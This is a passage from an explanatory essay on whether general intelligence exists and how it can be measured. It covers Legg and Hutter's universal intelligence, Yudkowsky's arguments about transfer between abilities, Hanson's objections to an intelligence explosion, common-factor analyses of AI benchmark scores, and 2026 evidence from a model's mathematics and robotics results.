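- 2^(−*K*(μ)) is the weight of the environment. Each extra bit halves it, so an environment with a 10-bit description counts 1,024 times as much as one that needs 20 bits.
- Υ(π), the weighted sum, is the agent's universal intelligence.

Legg and Hutter could not weight all environments equally, because there are infinitely many. They gave simpler ones more weight, following Occam's razor, which favours the simplest explanation that fits the data. Someone who sees 2, 4, 6, 8 expects 10 next, although the formula 2*k*⁴ − 20*k*³ + 70*k*² − 98*k* + 48 fits the same four numbers and gives 58 next. An agent that makes simple guesses, such as 10, will tend to score well. The no-free-lunch theorem does not rule this out, because it applies only when all problems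 count equally.

Deep Blue scores very low on this measure. It does extremely well in one fairly complex environment, chess, but badly in almost all others. Legg and Hutter rank it below a crude learner that records which actions have earned rewards after each observation and usually repeats the best one.

Universal intelligence is an absolute standard, but not a neutral one. Nobody can calculate Kolmogorov complexity exactly, so any practical test would need a substitute. The weights are also open to dispute. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the wide range of environments but rejects Occam's razor as a reason for giving simple ones more weight.

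The choice of reference computer causes a deeper problem. Switching computers changes *K* by at most a fixed number of bits, which Legg and Hutter thought would be small for any reasonable choice. A change of 20 bits hardly matters to a description a million bits long, but it can multiply an environment's weight in the sum by about a million. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) proves that AIXI, the theoretical agent with the highest score on one reference computer, can score close to the minimum on another, and that any computable way of acting, including Deep Blue's, can score close to the maximum on a suitably chosen computer.

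*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) contrasts this with pure prediction, where changing the reference computer adds only a limited number of mistakes. A predictor sees the next item whatever it guessed, so it can correct a bad starting assumption. But an agent that wrongly expects an action to be disastrous may never try it, and never discover the mistake.

### The continuum fallacy

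Yudkowsky's page warns against a particular way of arguing from the limits of intelligence:

1. Some small programs can solve problems that much larger minds cannot.
2. There is therefore no perfectly general intelligence, only a continuum of minds that can solve more and more problems.
3. There is therefore nothing remarkable about how many more domains humans can learn than chimpanzees, and no reason to expect a sharp jump in generality from an AI.

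Yudkowsky accepts the first two steps but not the third. One of his names for the mistake is the continuum fallacy, which means dismissing a large difference because it is a difference of degree. Humans and chimpanzees may each handle only a tiny share of all possible problems, but one share can still be far larger than the other. In the MIRI reply, he proposes testing any argument against superhuman general intelligence by asking whether it would also prove that humans cannot perform much better than chimpanzees. The no-free-lunch theorem fails this test because it applies equally to both species. Yudkowsky's point removes one bad reason for ruling out a similar jump in generality by an AI, though an AI may still never make one.

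Goldfeder and colleagues grant that humans have an "incredible ability to adapt and specialize", so they don't commit the fallacy, but they object to calling that ability general. In place of AGI, they propose aiming for Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence, an AI that can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and to do useful tasks that humans can't. Such an AI would easily count as generally intelligent in Yudkowsky's sense. Goldfeder and colleagues would measure it by how quickly it learns new skills, which is close to Yudkowsky and Soares's advice to judge a system by how much it learns.

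Much of the dispute is therefore about the word "general". Goldfeder and colleagues anticipate this objection and reply that words matter when they name the goal of a whole field, since researchers who think humans are general may aim too narrowly at imitating them. That is a reasonable argument for choosing another name, but it doesn't affect the question of how widely humans can learn.

### Adaptation and specialisation

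Some of the disagreement is factual. Goldfeder and colleagues say that humans adapt well only within the range of tasks they evolved to address. Taken strictly, this is false, because humans learn to write software and fly aeroplanes, which they did not evolve to do. Children also learned Cantlon and Piantadosi's artificial odd-one-out task far faster than chimpanzees did. Chess doesn't support their claim either. Carlsen loses to computers, but he plays a game that no chimpanzee could learn and that neither species evolved to play.

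A weaker version of the claim is more plausible. One commenter on *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence* suspected that people can learn a new domain only if they can translate it into a form of thinking that comes naturally to them. If so, human generality would be limited, and people should do badly at tasks that don't translate well, such as searching through millions of chess positions. But people have translated many domains, from calculus to chemical engineering, and Yudkowsky needs only that breadth for his comparison with chimpanzees.

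Goldfeder and colleagues also argue that a specialist will usually beat a generalist with the same resources. A system that spread finite energy over infinitely many tasks would have almost none for each. Organisms face trade-offs too, similar to those Gopnik describes between stages of life, and training an AI on several tasks at once can make it worse at some of them. Their leading example is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes. It made dramatic progress by concentrating on that one problem, and they doubt that an AI that also had to fold laundry could match it.

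The 2014 forum post contains a simple model in which the specialist wins. Suppose three minds cost the same to build and have the following scores for social, spatial and scientific intelligence. A mind's power is the product of its scores, so a weakness in any area greatly reduces its power.

| Mind | Social | Spatial | Scientific | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 10 | 10 | 10 | 1,000 |
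| Partly specialised | 20 | 20 | 5 | 2,000 |
| Highly specialised | 100 | 5 | 5 | 2,500 |

The specialist still comes out ahead, but only because the model assumes that these three minds require the same resources. A commenter cited humans as evidence against that kind of assumption, since they had specialised in hundreds of fields, such as programming, before evolution produced a species specialised in any of them. The post's author replied that a little understanding and planning may be enough to achieve a lot.

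How much training a generalist saves depends on how much its tasks have in common. Suppose each of 100 tasks takes ten units of training, and nine of the ten are the same for every task. Training 100 specialists takes 1,000 units, while training one generalist takes 9 + 100 = 109. A specialist that received all 109 units would probably still beat the generalist at its one task. If the tasks have nothing in common, the generalist saves nothing, and learning one task may interfere with another. Specialisation makes most sense when a single problem is worth all the available training, as protein structure may be. A generalist has the advantage when many tasks overlap, or when nobody knows in advance which ones will come up.

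Goldfeder and colleagues acknowledge that training on several tasks can help when the tasks share an underlying structure. They add that some apparently general AI models work by sending each query to a specialised subset of their parameters. This design is compatible with Yudkowsky's view that a general ability can be made of specialised parts.

Goldblum and colleagues describe how machine learning has long been moving towards generality, with transformers, a single type of neural network, taking over tasks that once needed separate methods. This is evidence that the tasks have a good deal in common, even where engineers still train a new network for each one.

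## How close one AI ability is to another

Yudkowsky's thesis leads him to ask how close, in design, an AI that can do X is to one that can do Y. If most of the mental work behind X also serves Y, an AI built for X needs only a small change to do Y as well. In the earlier arithmetic, where every task shared nine of its ten units of training with the rest, the first task took ten units and each further task took one. Many proposals for safe AI assume that developers can build a useful ability without building a dangerous one, so they depend on how much extra work the dangerous ability would take.

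### Blue cars and Tic-Tac-Toe

Yudkowsky starts with a deliberately silly proposal to make AI safe by building one that knows how to do good things but not bad things. He compares this to asking for an AI that can drive blue cars but not red ones. An imaginary sceptic replies that there is no such thing as general car-driving intelligence, because blue and red cars look different, a specialised blue-car driver would be more efficient, and the two sets of cars will never face exactly the same problems. Yudkowsky answers that nobody can list in advance every stretch of asphalt a blue car will cross, so a reliable driver has to cope with a range of problems, and red cars pose the same range. An engineer would have to add a special feature to stop the AI from driving red cars, and if that feature failed, the AI could drive them.

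Yudkowsky rejects the other extreme, the view that even Tic-Tac-Toe requires an algorithm general enough to do anything a human can. He replies that even Go turned out not to need one.

Between these extremes he lists four positions that people have actually defended:

- An AI that only makes predictions needs far fewer abilities than an agent, so nobody could easily turn it into one.
- An AI that writes plans for humans to carry out solves less dangerous problems than an agent, and is not a small step away from a very dangerous one.
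- AI that assists humans, with a person always involved, will not lead immediately to superintelligences that act alone.
- An AI can be a superhuman engineer at a given moment and still know little about human psychology.

Yudkowsky leaves these disputes open. He thinks people's answers depend on how far they expect different domains to break down into similar problems, and on whether they think general intelligence solves those problems well compared with specialised algorithms.

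Language models have since provided some evidence about how close predictors are to agents. Developers first train them to predict the next word of a text, and have turned the same models into agents that write software and control robots. The change took further training and several years rather than a few seconds, but several companies have made it. Language models also make an AI that knows engineering but no psychology seem less natural, because a model that learns engineering from internet text will also learn about people from it. A single-purpose system like AlphaFold still fits that description.

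### General intelligence without an explosion

Someone can believe in general intelligence without expecting a rapid capability gain, and vice versa. Yudkowsky gives two ways AI could pull far ahead of humans without a better general algorithm. It might run much faster and spread over many computers that exchange information more quickly than people can talk. Or an AI that was very good at programming might write itself a new specialised ability whenever it needed one. Humans can't evolve new areas of cortex that quickly, so the AI could overtake them in one field after another, even if the fields had little in common.

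Yudkowsky observes that the two beliefs still tend to go together, and he gives two reasons why they should. If 100 domains share a problem, a better method for that problem helps in all 100, so an AI gains more by working on it. An ability to rewrite its own algorithms would also be a general ability, since it would help the AI acquire many others. Both reasons concern how much an improvement is worth, not how hard the next one will be to find, so someone could accept both and still expect slow progress.

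The economist Robin Hanson rejects the rapid gain and much of the reasoning behind it. He debated Yudkowsky on the subject in late 2008 and later parodied the idea of an intelligence explosion as a "betterness explosion", in which someone discovers a grand theory of betterness, uses it to improve his health, his jokes and his business, then improves the theory itself, and soon rules the world. This sounds absurd because better health and better jokes have no ingredient in common that a theory could be about. Hanson thought "intelligence" was a similar word, used for success at many mental tasks that share no single quantity a designer could increase.

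The parody assumes that mental tasks have no more in common than jokes and health do, which is the point in dispute. Yudkowsky has a reason to think they have more in common, since humans became better than chimpanzees at so many of them. Hanson gives fuller reasons in a passage from his book *The Age of Em*, which Muehlhauser (2016) quotes in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*. He compares brains to cities and ecosystems, in which "architecture matters less than a mass of capable detail". He also thinks that many distinct brain modules contribute to each task, and that this explains the common factor in IQ scores.

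Scores on different tasks can correlate even if no module serves every task. Suppose a mind has 100 independent modules of equal importance, and each task uses a random 60 of them. Two tasks will share 36 modules on average, so scores on them will correlate at about 36/60 = 0.6. Correlated scores are therefore not enough to infer a single master ability. But Yudkowsky never claimed there was one, and in this model a mind equipped for one task already has about 60% of what it needs for any other. Hanson's modules are more of a problem for the intelligence explosion. Improving one module makes each task that uses it only slightly easier, so an AI would need a great many separate discoveries.

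Hanson also argued that high-level architecture had mattered only modestly in 60 years of AI research. Transformers have since taken over tasks that used to need separate methods, which counts against his argument. But a transformer can do very little until developers train it on enormous amounts of data, and much of Hanson's "capable detail" may come from that data.

### One factor behind AI test scores

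Researchers have looked for a common factor in AI models' scores on benchmarks (standard tests for AI), as Spearman did in pupils' results across school subjects. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) uses tests of general knowledge, mathematics, programming and science. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) analyses ten benchmarks, and *AGC-Bench* (2026) covers six domains of creative work. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* draws on a collection of 39 benchmarks but excludes the oldest. The table gives the share of the differences between models that a single factor explains.

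| Analysis | Models | Tests | Share explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |
| *AGC-Bench* | 83 | 6 | 81.5% |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Epoch AI | not given | up to 39 | about 50% |

For people, the usual figure is 40–60%, according to Krakauer. The shares are not directly comparable, because a single factor explains more when there are fewer tests. If every pair of *K* tests correlates at *r*, the share is

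(1 + (*K* − 1) · *r*) / *K*

With *r* at 0.5, this gives 60% for five tests and 51% for 39. Correlations are easier to compare. Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between those in different categories, so a model's score in one field predicts its score in another almost as well as its score on a similar test does.

These correlations could exist without any shared ability. Suppose companies had to train their models separately on law, chemistry and programming, and training on one subject didn't help with the others. A company with ten times the budget would still do better at all three. Epoch AI calls this the "contingent" possibility. In the "deep" possibility, a single ability governs all the scores and developers can only raise them together. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both cases.

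Progress over time has a similar effect, because newer models are better at nearly everything. When Krakauer removed the trend, the share in the 19 models fell from 90% to 77%. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2026) examined the influence of model size, using 19 groups of tasks from a public leaderboard. One factor accounted for 72% of the variance the tasks shared, and Kearns considers it a proxy for parameter count. Adjusting for size reduced the average correlation between tasks from 0.64 to 0.48.

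Most of the correlation therefore remained, and size explained less than half of the variation in the dominant factor. That factor also broke up into smaller ones when Kearns put the scores on a different scale, even without size in the analysis, so it may partly reflect how the benchmarks count points. Size is also not a clear alternative to general intelligence, since Yudkowsky's list of what separates humans from chimpanzees includes bigger brains. A larger network could be better at learning in general, or it could just have room for more separate skills.

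Krakauer thinks the common factor is weakening as models specialise. It explained 92% of the differences on four tests among models released from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64% among those released from September 2024 onwards. The later group contains just four models, however. Krakauer also notes that after removing the common factor, most of the remaining correlations between the five tests are negative, with an average of −0.24. That average can arise without any specialisation. If the factor weights the five tests almost equally, what remains of each model's scores must add up to roughly zero, which forces an average correlation of about −1/4. The individual pairs are more informative. Scores on hard mathematics and hard science questions are still positively correlated, as are scores on simple arithmetic problems and programming.

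Epoch AI found a second, much weaker factor that it named "Claudiness", after Anthropic's Claude models. Models that scored high on it were good at working as agents but relatively poor at vision and advanced mathematics. Anthropic had concentrated on agents that write code, and Epoch AI took this as slight evidence that the effort had not carried over to mathematics. The weakness in mathematics didn't last. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson recounts in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) that in November 2026 Anthropic released a proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis and then one of Valiant's conjecture, an algebraic relative of the P versus NP problem. Anthropic may have trained its models harder on mathematics, or general improvements may have been enough, and we can't tell which from test scores. A better test is to train a model on one thing and see whether it improves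 at another.

### An algorithm and a humanoid robot

OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra has abilities that few people would expect to find together. In November 2026, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published an algorithm for finding a minimum spanning tree, the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects all the points of a network. The algorithm makes no random choices, and its running time grows only in proportion to the size of the network. Computer scientists had been looking for such an algorithm for decades. According to Aaronson, the three researchers wrote that Astra had generated the main ideas and that they had verified, simplified and clarified them.

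The same model can control a robot. In Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), language models operated a simulated humanoid in ten household and industrial tasks, and Astra did best, with 61 successes in 100 attempts. The robotics company XDOF also tested Astra with a real two-armed robot on 16 tasks, 30 times each. The Chinese technology outlet 量子位 reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026) that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 41.2% of the time, compared with 19.6% for GPT-6 Astra two months earlier. It tied a knot in a rope and spread out a T-shirt, which no AI had managed in this test before.

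Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) ranks two language models above every system designed specifically for robots. This counts against the argument that a specialist will usually beat a generalist, though the generalists probably had far more training in total.

Robot control may be a case of one ability leading to another. Williams (2026), in *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, reports that OpenAI presented GPT-6 Astra in September as better at using computers. Its demonstrations included three-dimensional models of a house and a car transmission, and the leap in spatial reasoning made people wonder whether it could also control robots. An OpenAI employee gave it a cheap robot arm and some paintbrushes, and by the fifth attempt it had painted a very good copy of a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge. This would be strong evidence for Yudkowsky's thesis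 if OpenAI had trained Astra only for computer work. But OpenAI has a robotics team, and outsiders don't know whether the training data included robot control.

Some of the skill may also come from other software. Anthropic found that language models mostly fail when they move a robot's joints directly, but do much better when they supervise a trained controller.

Astra contributed the main ideas for an algorithm that specialists had failed to find for decades, yet it failed 39 of 100 attempts at tasks that include household chores. Yudkowsky's comparison of walking with calculus suggests why this need not be surprising. A mind that evolution never prepared for physical tasks could well find it easier to devise an algorithm than to do a chore.

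### Strange intelligence

Tasks that seem almost identical to people can also be far apart for an AI. Haznitrama and colleagues gave models a game in which the player opens boxes to find hidden tokens and tries not to reopen empty ones. The models could see a full record of their earlier moves. GPT-5 scored 0.63 out of 1 when it saw only pictures, and 0.99 when text accompanied them, although the text added no new information. The format made no significant difference for the human players. Newer models have overtaken GPT-5, so the size of the gap is out of date, but the result is still a reason not to judge the distance between AI abilities by human intuition.

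The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, expect AI to keep having such unfamiliar patterns of strength and weakness. They define intelligence much as Legg and Hutter do, but deny that anyone can rank all minds on a single scale of intelligence. Doing so would require listing every kind of task and deciding how much each one counts, and another equally reasonable set of weights would produce a different ranking. For example, many people find abstract picture puzzles easy and graduate-level science questions very hard, while many AI models have shown the opposite pattern. Whether the people or the models rank higher depends on how much weight the puzzles get.

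Chilson and Schwitzgebel conclude that a bizarre mistake doesn't prove that an AI lacks general intelligence, just as optical illusions don't prove that humans lack it. An excellent IQ score also doesn't prove that an AI has broad abilities, because the link between IQ and other abilities is a fact about humans.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel's argument rules out a precise ranking, but Yudkowsky's comparison with chimpanzees doesn't need one. If one mind can learn nearly everything that another can and a great deal more, it ranks higher under almost any weighting of abilities. Chilson and Schwitzgebel themselves accept that chess programs are narrower than humans "by almost any plausible metric of narrowness". When each mind is better at some things, as with Astra and a human, it makes little sense to ask which is more intelligent overall, though one can still ask how much extra training either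 would need to learn a particular task.

### Learning a domain from scratch

Four scholars at the University of California San Diego argued in 2026 that language models already have general intelligence. If the standard is how many domains a system performs well in, they have a strong case, and occasional failures don't refute it. Yudkowsky's standard is the ability to learn domains, including ones the system had no information about when it started running.

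It isn't obvious when that moment comes for a language model. Yudkowsky compares it to birth, when a human has no built-in knowledge of relativity or skyscrapers. A neural network also starts training without this knowledge, and one training process teaches it about both, along with law and chemistry. If the moment is the start of training, language models meet the standard easily. But if it comes when a company releases the model, the model's knowledge of law and chemistry no longer counts as evidence, and it has to learn something new after training. A new algorithm for spanning trees doesn't qualify, because it is a discovery in a field the model already knew.

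The humanoid test comes closer. Each model practised a task five times, kept only the notes and code it had written, and then faced ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and details. By contrast, the robots in Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots* learn a task after a person has guided them through it hundreds of times. Astra's 61 successes suggest that a model can apply a little experience to new situations without any change to its network. The total doesn't show how much the practice helped, which would require comparing the same model with and without it. A model that has read about robots also starts with more than a slight knowledge of them.

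A stricter test would use a domain that is missing from the training data. Epoch AI proposes a similar test, which would check whether scores on an unusual benchmark still follow the common factor. But it says outsiders don't know what the models were trained on, so they can't tell what would be unusual for the models.
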